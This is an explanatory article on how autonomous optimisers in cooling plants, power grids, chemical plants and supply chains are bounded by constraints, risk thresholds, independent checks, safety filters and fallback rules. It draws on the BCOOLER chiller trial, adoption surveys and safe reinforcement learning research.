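# Constraints, risk thresholds and escalation for autonomous optimisation in supply chains, energy grids and production lines

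## What autonomous optimisation engines do in industry

An autonomous optimisation engine, or optimiser, is software that repeatedly chooses the actions it predicts will score best on a stated objective, such as the lowest energy use or the fewest late deliveries. Factories use optimisers to set temperatures and flows, grid operators use them to decide which power stations run, and retailers and manufacturers use them to decide what to order and when. Some optimisers only advise, but others act without waiting for a person, so a faulty sensor or a badly stated goal can affect pumps, generators or suppliers before anyone has checked the decision. Companies therefore limit what these optimisers can do and set up ways to take them out of service.

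### One decision cycle

Many large buildings have a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it round the building to take heat out of the air. Fixed rules usually decide which machines run and how hard. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane replaced those rules with a learning program called BCOOLER on alternate days.

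Every five minutes the program read about 50 measurements, including water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running. It then had one minute to choose an action. It generated up to 100,000 candidates, and for each one a group of ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 other values that had to stay within limits. The program discarded any candidate likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed, and sent it to the building's management system. About one time in twenty it tried a promising but less certain action instead, to gather data. The next measurements, five minutes later, showed the effect.

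The objective here was to minimise energy use. The optimiser could choose twelve quantities, called decision variables, including the number of pumps running, the flow of water and the temperature of each chiller. Several were setpoints, which are target values that a lower-level controller is designed to maintain. The program could set a chiller's target water temperature anywhere from 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and the chiller's own controller then brought the water to that temperature.

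In a three-month test at each site, the program used 9 percent less energy than the rules at a university campus and 13 percent less at a mixed-use commercial building. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and left out the two hours after each handover. The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near capacity and the program had few options. The companies that built the program also ran the test, though they had tuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

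An optimiser runs in advisory mode when a person carries out or rejects each recommendation, and in closed loop when its actions take effect directly. Control engineers use "closed loop" more widely, for any controller that corrects itself from measurements, so a plant under human command still contains many closed loops. Google's data centres moved from advisory mode to closed loop. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that Google introduced a recommendation system for cooling in 2016, and that operators learned from its advice but found it too laborious to carry out. The later system runs every five minutes, a rate at which a person would face 288 decisions a day.

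In 2018 Google let the software control cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40 percent of cooling energy under the advisory system. Gamble and Gao reported about 30 percent for the closed loop, up from 12 percent at its launch, and explained that Google had deliberately restricted the software to a narrower operating range, which reduced the savings. The two percentages may use different baselines, so the gap between them is at best a rough measure of the savings lost to that restriction.

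### Four kinds of optimiser

In mathematical programming, an engineer writes the problem as equations: choose *x* to minimise a cost *f(x)*, subject to *g(x)* ≤ 0, where *x* holds the decision variables and *g* expresses the limits. A solver then searches for the best *x*, and for many classes of problem it can prove how close its answer is to the optimum. Grid operators use the method to divide production among generators, and manufacturers use it to plan output. Large problems take time to solve. ERCOT, which manages the grid for about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, uses a calculation to find the cheapest power flows that would remain safe if equipment failed. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), this takes so much computing that the operator has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

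Model predictive control repeatedly solves a smaller problem of the same kind. A model of the plant predicts how temperatures, pressures or flows will move over a short horizon. The controller works out the best sequence of moves, carries out only the first, then measures again and recalculates. One controller in *Economic model predictive control of integrated energy systems* (2022) does this every five seconds and looks twelve steps, or one minute, ahead. The model is expensive because somebody has to build, validate and maintain it for each site. Luo and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer learning from data.

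Reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's model with experience. The program receives a reward after each action (for BCOOLER, the negative of the energy used) and learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Experience is hard to get because a plant that records data every five minutes yields only about 300 samples a day, and operators don't want software to try bad actions on running machinery. Old records from rule-based control were of limited help because the rules had made much the same choices throughout. Networks trained on those records often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone. Luo and colleagues eventually set the rule-based records aside, although there were about ten times as many of them, and trained on the data the program had gathered itself.

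Agents built on large language models are the newest kind of optimisation engine. An agent connects a language model, which produces text in answer to text, to other software so that it can look things up, run calculations and issue commands. Much of the work that grid companies have in mind for language models is advisory. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool called aLLarMa that sorts alarms for control-room staff and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, objected in the trade magazine POWER that an algorithm that gives a slightly different answer each time may suit drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. An agent can avoid part of this problem by passing the calculation to a conventional solver, but the model's output still determines what problem the solver is given and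 how the result is used.

### The layers of industrial control

Engineers commonly describe the hierarchy of industrial control with the Purdue model, which runs from the devices that touch the physical process up to the business's office systems. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad.

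| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one machine or line | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | Early warning of equipment faults |
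| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of process data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Workflow, analysis of plant and business data together |

An optimiser for a plant usually sits in the supervisory layers, at level 2 or 3, and does not move valves directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that, in the cooling case, the program recommends setpoints and the existing controllers track them. An optimiser that places purchase orders works higher up, among the business systems, and affects the physical world only through suppliers, warehouses and carriers.

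Chemical plants show this layering most clearly. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes three layers: an economic optimiser that revises the production setpoints every few hours or days, a supervisory controller (usually model predictive control) that works towards them, and a regulatory layer that makes the equipment follow within seconds. The layers have to run at different speeds because, if an upper layer issues a new target before the one below has settled at the last, each reacts to the other's unfinished adjustments. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) therefore ties the pace of the coordinating controller to the slowest subsystem below it.

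A single optimiser for all the layers would in principle do better than separate ones, but the combined problem can become very large. In an example from *Hierarchical planning-scheduling-control* (2023), one production plan depends on 12 scheduling problems, each of which depends on up to 70 control problems, for a total of up to 840 control problems. Companies conventionally solve the layers in sequence instead, using the targets from each layer as fixed inputs to the next, whether or not they suit conditions on the plant floor.

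### How much time a decision allows

The time available for a decision varies most on energy grids. When a short circuit occurs, protective relays have to detect it and signal the circuit breakers within milliseconds, which leaves no time for human approval or lengthy calculation. Other decisions can wait for hours, so a person has time to read an optimiser's plan for the next day's generation. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, divides the operator's work into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch during the day and emergency operation. ERCOT's newer forecasting tools predict conditions two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

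Most decisions in plants are made on a timescale of seconds to minutes, although a single plant can involve several timescales. In the chiller trial, a change of water flow took effect within about five minutes. The limits allowed a chiller to be switched on or off no more than once every two hours, and the order in which the chillers took turns could change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues used a separate set of rules to decide how many chillers ran and did not let the program control their order, because its network predicted only fifteen minutes ahead, which was too short to evaluate either decision.

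Supply chains operate on timescales of hours to weeks. A retailer may recalculate its orders every night, and goods from an overseas factory may take weeks to arrive. This leaves time for a person to check an unusual order, though hardly enough to check every line when a company stocks thousands of products. The delay also means that a purchasing optimiser may repeat the same mistake many times before the first delivery reveals it, whereas a cooling optimiser gets the result of a poor choice at its next reading.

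### How far closed-loop use has gone by 2026

How widely industry uses autonomous optimisation depends on which kind of optimiser one counts. The older methods are common in the process industries. IoT Analytics' *State of digital in process manufacturing* found that 78 percent of process manufacturers had adopted advanced process control, a family of methods that includes model predictive control. That figure counts companies and doesn't measure how many of their units the software runs or how much of the day operators leave it on.

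Optimisers that learn from data have spread much less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence from commercial cooling as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one used there. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) adds a few more cases, including sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and one commercial building in Northern Europe. Nearly all of these cases involve cooling and ventilation, where mistakes tend to show up slowly and as discomfort.

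Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 140 manufacturing organisations, and 18 percent reported using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems". That category probably includes robots, so the share using a learned optimiser to control process settings should be lower. Only about one in five AI use cases had spread consistently across sites. In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 48 percent of manufacturers were still only piloting AI. Both firms sell advice to the companies they survey.

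Data-centre operators remain wary of autonomous control, although their industry supplied the best-known success. The Uptime Institute (2025) reported that most would allow AI to analyse sensor data but not to control equipment. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators and again found that trust was highest for low-risk uses. Techstrong IT's *Survey Enterprise IT Shifts Off Premises as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026) reports from the same survey that trust was much lower for autonomous control of equipment settings, and that the share who believed AI improves a facility's efficiency had fallen from 58 to 52 percent in a year. These findings reflect opinions and do not show how many facilities have installed such systems.

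The best evidence on grids comes from an operator, ERCOT. In August 2025 it was using machine learning to forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and was developing a tool to detect pricing errors. It listed reinforcement learning only as a possible future use. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise describes growth in forecasting and planning but little real-time autonomous control. Grids have used automated relays and dispatch calculations for decades, but learned controllers remain rare.

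Supply chains are harder to judge, because the available percentages come from companies that sell the software. In a RELEX Solutions survey of 514 leaders in January 2026, 54 percent wanted AI to recommend and people to decide, while 10 percent would trust it to decide alone (The Shelby Report, 2026). A Blue Yonder survey put the use of AI agents at 8 percent (IT Supply Chain, *Fewer Supply Chain Leaders Say Their Organisations Are Ready for the Future*, 2026). These results are somewhat easier to believe because they don't help the vendors promote their products. Caleb Thomson of the analyst firm Gartner similarly said that few organisations, even among the leaders, had truly embedded AI in their core operations (Gartner, 2026).

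A much more optimistic figure comes from a study commissioned by Schneider Electric, which makes automation equipment. Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, reports that 400 energy and chemical executives and plant managers placed their organisations at 3.52 on a five-level scale of autonomy. These are self-ratings, and the scale does not measure how many plants let an optimiser act without approval. Koch, whose company competes in the same market, calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

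### The four parts of the framework

The small chiller trial had all the parts of a framework for bounding an optimiser. Constraints are conditions that an action or its result must satisfy, and Luo and colleagues wrote 59 for the program's actions and 24 for the plant's measured state. An independent check is a mechanism outside the optimiser that can block, alter or override its actions, as the building management system could when it classed an action as unsafe. A risk threshold is a stated level that triggers a specified response. In the trial, the plant stopped accepting the program's commands if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Escalation passes the decision to someone with more authority while a fallback keeps the equipment running. The old rules took over the chillers, and after a manual shut-off the program stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

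## Constraints on what the optimiser may do

An optimiser either meets a constraint or breaks it. One of the constraints in the chiller trial was that the water sent to the building should be no warmer than 45°F, and water at 44°F satisfies that limit just as well as water at 43°F. An objective, such as reducing the energy bill, has no stopping point, because the optimiser can always look for a lower bill.

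An engineer can also express the same concern as a penalty, subtracting an amount from the optimiser's score for every degree above 45°F. The optimiser will then exceed 45°F whenever the energy saved adds more to the score than the penalty takes away. A preference is looser still. The operator might like the pumps to wear evenly, other things being equal, without requiring the plant to reach any particular level.

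An optimiser may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one if the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty. Whether a limit should be hard or soft depends on who suffers when the plant exceeds it. In *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021) simulated a system that pipes chilled water from one station to many buildings. Such a system can draw up to 100 megawatts, enough for a grid operator to pay for it to cut its consumption on request. They treated the promised cut as a critical constraint, because a shortfall could threaten the stability of the grid. They included comfort inside the buildings in the reward instead, so rooms could get somewhat warmer while the station delivered the cut.

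### Writing the problem out

Luo and colleagues wrote the chiller problem as a constrained optimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the program has to

maximise E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

subject to *x* ≤ *a*ₜ ≤ *y* at every step *t*,

and *c*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁, …, *s*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ *u*.

The reward *r*ₜ is the negative of the energy used in one five-minute step. The factor *γ* gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over everything uncertain, such as the weather. The action *a*ₜ contains the setpoints and on/off choices, and *x* and *y* are their lowest and highest permitted values. The state *s*ₜ contains the sensor readings. The function *c* returns one feature of the coming states, typically the highest reading of a particular sensor over the next *k* steps, and *u* is the limit on that feature. In the trial, those *k* steps covered fifteen minutes.

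Software can guarantee bounds on its actions because it chooses them. If a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F, the program checks each setpoint against that limit before sending it and never sends a higher one. This guarantee covers only the command, since a worn valve may still fail to carry it out.

The program can influence the state but can't set it directly. The water temperature in fifteen minutes depends on the setpoint, but also on the weather, the number of people in the building and what the plant was doing earlier. The program therefore has to predict the temperature, and it keeps within the limit only as reliably as it predicts. Luo and colleagues required the program to satisfy the action constraints with certainty, but aimed to satisfy the state constraints only if the prediction was correct.

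Some of the limits also varied. The bound on one temperature was calculated from six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and others values that the facility manager had chosen and might change. Together, the limits define the operating envelope, the set of states and actions within which the optimiser is authorised to work. This envelope is usually narrower than what the equipment can withstand.

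### Four ways to state a limit

Researchers write safety limits in several ways, and the formulas look similar but differ in ways that matter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, including the hard bound, the limit on expected cost and the chance constraint in the table below. In the table, *c*ₜ is a safety cost, for example 1 for each reading above the limit and 0 otherwise, and P is probability. For simplicity, the table omits the discount factor.

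| Formulation | Formula | Breaches it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | *c*ₜ ≤ *d* at every step, with probability 1 | None |
| Penalty in the objective | maximise E[Σ(*r*ₜ − *λc*ₜ)] | Any that gain more reward than they cost |
| Limit on expected cost | maximise E[Σ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d* | Long ones, if quieter days bring the average down |
| Chance constraint | P(an unsafe state at any step) ≤ *δ* | Long or severe ones, if they are rare |

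Limiting expected cost produces a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second running total, the cost, and requires its average to stay within a budget *d*. Wachi and colleagues say this version is popular because cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, so existing methods carry over.

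However, the budget is an average. Suppose a manager allows an average of ten readings a day above the temperature limit, out of the 288 that a five-minute cycle produces. A steady plant exceeds the limit for ten readings, or 50 minutes, every day. An erratic plant stays within the limit on 27 days of a thirty-day month and exceeds it for 100 readings, or more than eight hours, on each of the other three. Both average ten a day, so both satisfy the constraint.

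Office workers might tolerate eight hours of overheating, but it could ruin a room full of servers. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) therefore argues that data centre cooling must stay within its limits at all times in every episode.

A chance constraint gives a different answer for the same two plants. If the manager allows a breach on at most 10 percent of days, the erratic plant passes, with three bad days in thirty, and the steady one fails on every day of the month. The constraint counts bad days and ignores how bad they are. It is also difficult to solve directly, so researchers often replace it with something stricter and simpler. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that makes this possible:

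P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

To guarantee keeping bad days to 10 percent this way, the manager would have to cut the budget from ten unsafe readings a day to 0.1. This hundredfold cut could rule out plants that would have met the 10 percent limit anyway.

Penalties are the easiest of the four to add to a learning program, but operators can't tell from the weight *λ* where the plant will end up. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no weight produces the right answer. The task is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin *x* below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is 30 degrees, where cos *x* is about 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos *x* + *λ* sin *x*. For any *λ* below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin *x* is 1, twice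 the limit. For any *λ* above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, where sin *x* is 0 but cos *x* is 1, its worst possible value. The curve bulges upwards between these two ends, so no weight can put its lowest point at 30 degrees.

In convex problems, which have no such bulge, a suitable weight does exist, but someone has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues show a case in which an engineer wants to set half of a neural network's parameters to zero, and finding the weight that achieves this takes seven full training runs. They recommend methods that work from the stated limit itself, and use the Lagrangian method as an illustration. It lets the weight adjust itself during training: after each round the program updates the weight by the rule

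*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*C* − *d*)),

where *C* is the cost just measured, *d* is the budget and *η* sets the size of the step. The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls when there is slack. Many methods for constrained Markov decision processes work in this way.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties make it harder to hold anyone to account. An engineer who raises a stated limit has visibly relaxed a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, even if it lets the water get just as warm. They accept penalties for genuine preferences, and they concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and still break it on new data. Their argument concerns the training of neural networks, but Luo and colleagues had already met a similar difficulty at the chiller plants. Small breaches of the state limits were acceptable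 there, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty values.

### How BCOOLER applied its limits

BCOOLER worked by elimination. Four possible values for each continuous setting would have given about ten million combinations of settings, and the 59 constraints on actions cut these to about 100,000. For each remaining candidate, the ten networks predicted the highest or lowest value that every constrained sensor would reach in the next fifteen minutes. The program averaged the ten predictions to get a mean *μ*, and measured how widely they differed by their standard deviation *σ*. For an upper limit *u*, it kept an action only if

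*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*.

Suppose the limit on the chilled water is 7.0 °C and the multiplier *α* is 2. An action with a mean of 6.6 and a deviation of 0.3 comes to 7.2, so the program discards it. An action with a mean of 6.7 and a deviation of 0.1 comes to 6.9, so the program keeps it. Its predicted temperature is higher, but the networks' predictions are closer together. With the multiplier of 1 that Luo and colleagues used in the trials, both actions would pass, at 6.9 and 6.8.

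The multiplier resembles a chance constraint, but it doesn't correspond to a known probability. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, an action that only just passed would have about a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit with a multiplier of 1, and about a 2 percent chance with a multiplier of 2. But *σ* measures only the spread among the ten networks' predictions, and because all ten were trained on the same data, their predictions can be close together and still be wrong.

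The program also chose its occasional experiments from the remaining actions, so it didn't gather data by trying actions that it predicted would break a limit. Luo and colleagues preferred this search to a network that proposes actions directly, partly because the network would have needed careful tuning to satisfy so many constraints at once.

The evidence on constraints is weaker than the evidence for the savings of 9 and 13 percent. Luo and colleagues published compliance results for one of the two trials, and reported that the program satisfied the state constraints most of the time, about as often as the rules did. These results are averages over the whole trial, so, like a limit on expected cost, they don't show how long or how severe the worst breach was.

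Some of the breaches occurred because the team had set several limits so tight that the plant had also broken them under the old rules. The team worked with Trane to correct these limits. The building managers had been content with how the plant ran under the old rules, so comparing the program with those rules is more useful than looking at its raw breach rate. Part of the program's compliance came from people adjusting the limits by hand. The trials were too short, and the weather too variable, for the team to measure how much each adjustment had helped.

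Sometimes no action passed at all. The program then gave control back to the old rules, and the engineers looked for the constraints responsible.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

An empty list of candidates may mean that the limits contradict one another. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, which now takes two chillers. The second chiller stopped forty minutes ago and, to protect the machine, must stay off for at least two hours. No setting satisfies both limits. Returning to the old rules keeps the plant running but doesn't remove the conflict, since under those rules, too, either the water warms above 45°F or the chiller restarts early.

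Somebody has to decide in advance which limit gives way if two conflict. An engineer can do this by making the less important limit soft and keeping the other hard, as Yu and colleagues did when they put the promised reduction in power ahead of comfort. Luo and colleagues had no such ranking for their constraints on actions, and the program could not break any of them. When these constraints conflicted, the team had to work out with the facility manager which ones were necessary. They call this process error-prone, not least because facility managers had never had to state their requirements so exactly.

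A constraint that nobody wrote down is harder to detect, because the program keeps running normally. Luo and colleagues observed that a facility manager can easily tell when something is wrong in a given situation, but finds it very difficult to list every such situation in advance. Under fixed rules, a missing constraint may do little harm, because the plant uses only a few familiar settings. An optimiser that compares 100,000 combinations every five minutes may well pick one that the plant has never run. For example, if operators have always avoided running an old pump alone because it vibrates, but the program has no such constraint, the optimiser may run that pump alone to save energy.

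Engineers can reduce this risk by confining the program at first to settings close to those the plant has already used, though this gives up some savings. They can also watch the program, but this works only while someone who knows the plant is paying attention. In the trial, both Trane and the developers could switch the program off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, without having to name a limit it had broken.

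Faulty sensors undermine a correctly written limit, because the program can only check the reading. At one point in the trial, the sensors inside the chillers read about 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, which was used to check the 45°F limit. A chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading up to 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the building would have received water at 47°F while the records showed compliance.

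The team found many other faults in the data. Some sensors had stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the constraints. A limit of 45 is a different temperature if the sensor reports in Celsius. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, and the program filled short gaps with earlier readings. Engineers found other faults only when they studied the program's behaviour closely, or after the building's management system had already removed the program from control. Recalibrating a sensor can also cause trouble, because its readings shift at once and a network trained on the old readings starts to predict badly.

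Limits can also be so tight that the optimiser has nothing useful left to do. Luo and colleagues found this when they compared the optimiser's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that the optimiser would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Safety margins have the same effect. With a limit of 7.0 °C and a deviation of 0.3 °C, a multiplier of 2 requires a predicted temperature of 6.4 °C or less, and a multiplier of 4 requires 5.8 °C or less. Colder water takes more energy to produce, so a large enough margin can cancel the whole energy saving. If the plant cannot cool its water to 5.8 °C, a multiplier of 4 rules out every action.

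Limits that are too tight are easier to notice than missing ones, because the optimiser keeps handing back control or saves nothing. But engineers then come under pressure to loosen whichever limit is in the way, and they can't tell from the savings alone whether that limit was unnecessary.

### How well trained programs keep their limits

BCOOLER checked each candidate before acting. Much research on safe reinforcement learning instead trains a network to propose actions that already respect the limits. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It counted a method as safe on a task if the method's average cost over 128 test runs stayed below a budget of 25. The table shows four of the methods, with a program that ignores cost for comparison. The last column counts how often each had the highest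 reward among the methods that were safe on that task.

| Method | Safe on easy tasks (of 8) | Medium (of 8) | Hard (of 8) | Best safe result (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost subtracted from reward (PPOCost) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-adjusting penalty (PPOLag) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Penalty that grows after breaches (P3O) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Restricted learning steps (FOCOPS) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

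Subtracting the cost worked on most of the easy tasks and failed on most of the hard ones, much as Ramirez and colleagues would expect. The self-adjusting penalty kept within budget on all sixteen medium and hard tasks but never had the best safe result on any of them. The two methods that most often had the best safe result were over budget on several tasks, so no method was best on every task. When Tomilin and colleagues trained three of the constrained methods (PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS) on camera images instead of sensor readings, all three earned less reward and did not reliably stay within budget.

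"Safe" in these tests means safe only on average, so a method could pass with a record like the erratic plant's. The same is true of Safety Gymnasium, an older and widely used set of tests built around budgets for expected total cost, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Keeping even the average within its limit can be hard. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most algorithms struggled to settle on a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the constraint boundary.

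Newer methods have done better on some tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 percent on two simulated navigation tasks, with rewards close to the best of the competing methods. On a third task, its method had fewer violations than two rivals but gave up reward to do so. A violation rate of 0.5 percent would be good for a comfort limit but far too high for a limit that protects people or expensive machinery, unless there were a further safeguard.

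Tests on robots steering round obstacles are also a poor guide to factories and grids, where many decisions are on-or-off. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated environments closer to industrial practice, including stock control, power station scheduling, battery storage and chemical blending. Of the eight learning methods tested, the most reliable stayed within the limit on constraint violations in five environments. On blending and two versions of batch production scheduling, no method stayed within the limit while coming within 35 percent of the best possible reward.

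Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the structure of these problems. A robot that steers slightly too far left can correct by steering slightly right, but a slightly larger production batch may tie up a machine that another product needs and make a workable plan impossible. Learning methods that improve by small steps have trouble with such jumps, especially when the consequences appear several periods later.

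A conventional solver found the best answer to the same problems while enforcing every constraint. The comparison favours the solver, because most of the test problems were small and had no randomness, and the solver had exact equations. Its guarantee also applies only to those equations, so if they overstate a tank's capacity, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still overflow the tank. Still, where engineers have a trustworthy model, these results give them little safety reason to replace the solver with a learned program.

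Evidence from working plants remains scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned program in a production data centre, but lists safety during exploration among the unsolved problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. It describes one cooling program that first learned to imitate an existing controller and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. This greatly reduced temperature violations compared with building the limits into the reward, and still saved substantial power.

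## Independent checks that enforce the limits

BCOOLER checked its actions with the same networks that chose them, so an error in the networks' training data could distort both the choice and the check. Optimising for energy savings makes such errors more likely to matter, because warmer water takes less energy to produce. If the networks underestimate the water temperature an action will produce, that action may pass the check and then be chosen over safer ones because it uses less energy.

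Limits that a program learns during training can be weaker still. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested learning programs on simulated power grids, in tasks designed with grid operators. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, a program trained with a self-adjusting penalty for breaking the limits still broke them often, and its overloads were more severe than those of programs trained without the penalty. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

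### What independence requires

An independent check needs its own sensors, model and software, and the authority to act. If the main sensor at the chiller plant had read too low, a second program that relied on it would have approved the same overly warm water, whereas a separate thermometer would have shown the discrepancy. Likewise, a check that uses the optimiser's model to predict an action's effects repeats the optimiser's mistakes.

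The check needs separate software because a crash or faulty update in shared software can disable both the check and the optimiser. It also needs authority, meaning that it can act without the optimiser's cooperation and that the optimiser cannot change the limits or switch the check off.

Few checks are fully independent. The building management system in the chiller trial was separate from the program but probably relied on many of the same sensors. Duplicate instruments and models cost money, so engineers tend to reserve them for limits that protect people or expensive equipment.

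### Filters that simulate an action first

A safety filter, often called a shield in reinforcement learning, sits between the optimiser and the equipment. It uses a model of the plant to simulate each action the optimiser proposes. If the result stays within the limits, the filter passes the action on unchanged. If not, it substitutes another action, often the nearest one it predicts to be safe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a shield for grid batteries that steps in when an action would fill or drain a battery completely. According to the review, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the system to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

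A filter can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. For example, a water tank 5 m high has an operating limit of 4.5 m and is filled to 4.0 m. The optimiser proposes starting an upstream batch that can't be stopped once it begins and raises the level by 0.1 m a minute for ten minutes. A filter that simulates only one minute predicts 4.1 m and approves the batch. The level reaches the limit after five minutes and the brim after ten.

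*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can satisfy every constraint now and still be in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. A filter therefore has to keep the system within a control invariant set, a set of states in which every state has a permitted action that keeps the system in the set. One method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, approximates the largest such set by working backwards from the violations over a grid of possible states. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion, so the method suits only systems with few variables.

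Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed a predictive safety filter for learning programs in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. In Schoellig and colleagues' version, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the optimiser's proposal, stays within the limits at every step and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe. It carries out only the first action, then searches again at the next step. No such sequence begins with the batch, so the filter would block it.

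This need for an escape route can make a filter so cautious that it keeps a system safe but stops it from doing its job. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot travelling along a corridor while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly swept through. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. One filter, model predictive shielding, approved the robot's plan only if the robot could still retreat after one more step. It left the plan unchanged on 55.3 percent of steps, and the robot never reached its goal. Another filter, gatekeeper, also checked for retreats that would become possible within the next ten seconds. It left the plan unchanged on 87.5 percent of steps, and the robot reached its goal. These percentages are averages from only five trials.

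### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function reduces the look-ahead to a single inequality. The engineer defines a function *b* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then allows an action only if

*b*(*x*ₖ₊₁) − *b*(*x*ₖ) ≥ −*α*(*b*(*x*ₖ)),

where *x*ₖ is the present state and *x*ₖ₊₁ is the state that the model predicts for the next step. The function *α* is zero at zero, increases with *b* and never exceeds it. With *α*(*b*) = 0.2*b*, for example, the system may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step, so the margin shrinks but never runs out.

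For the tank, let the margin be *b* = 4.5 − *h*, where *h* is the level in metres. The tank's floor is 10 m², a pump removes 1 m³ a minute, and the filter acts once a minute. At a level of 3.5 m the margin is 1 m, so the level may rise by 0.2 m, which takes 2 m³ of water. The pump removes another 1 m³, so the filter allows an inflow of up to 3 m³ a minute. If the optimiser requests 4 m³ a minute, the filter sends 3, and if it requests 2, the filter passes the request unchanged. At 4.3 m the margin is 0.2 m, and the filter allows only 1.4 m³ a minute.

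The guarantee holds only if there is always a permitted action that satisfies the inequality. The inlet must be able to close as far as the formula requires, which is impossible while the unstoppable batch is running. Schoellig and colleagues say that a valid barrier function is generally difficult to construct for complicated systems and usually covers only part of the truly safe region.

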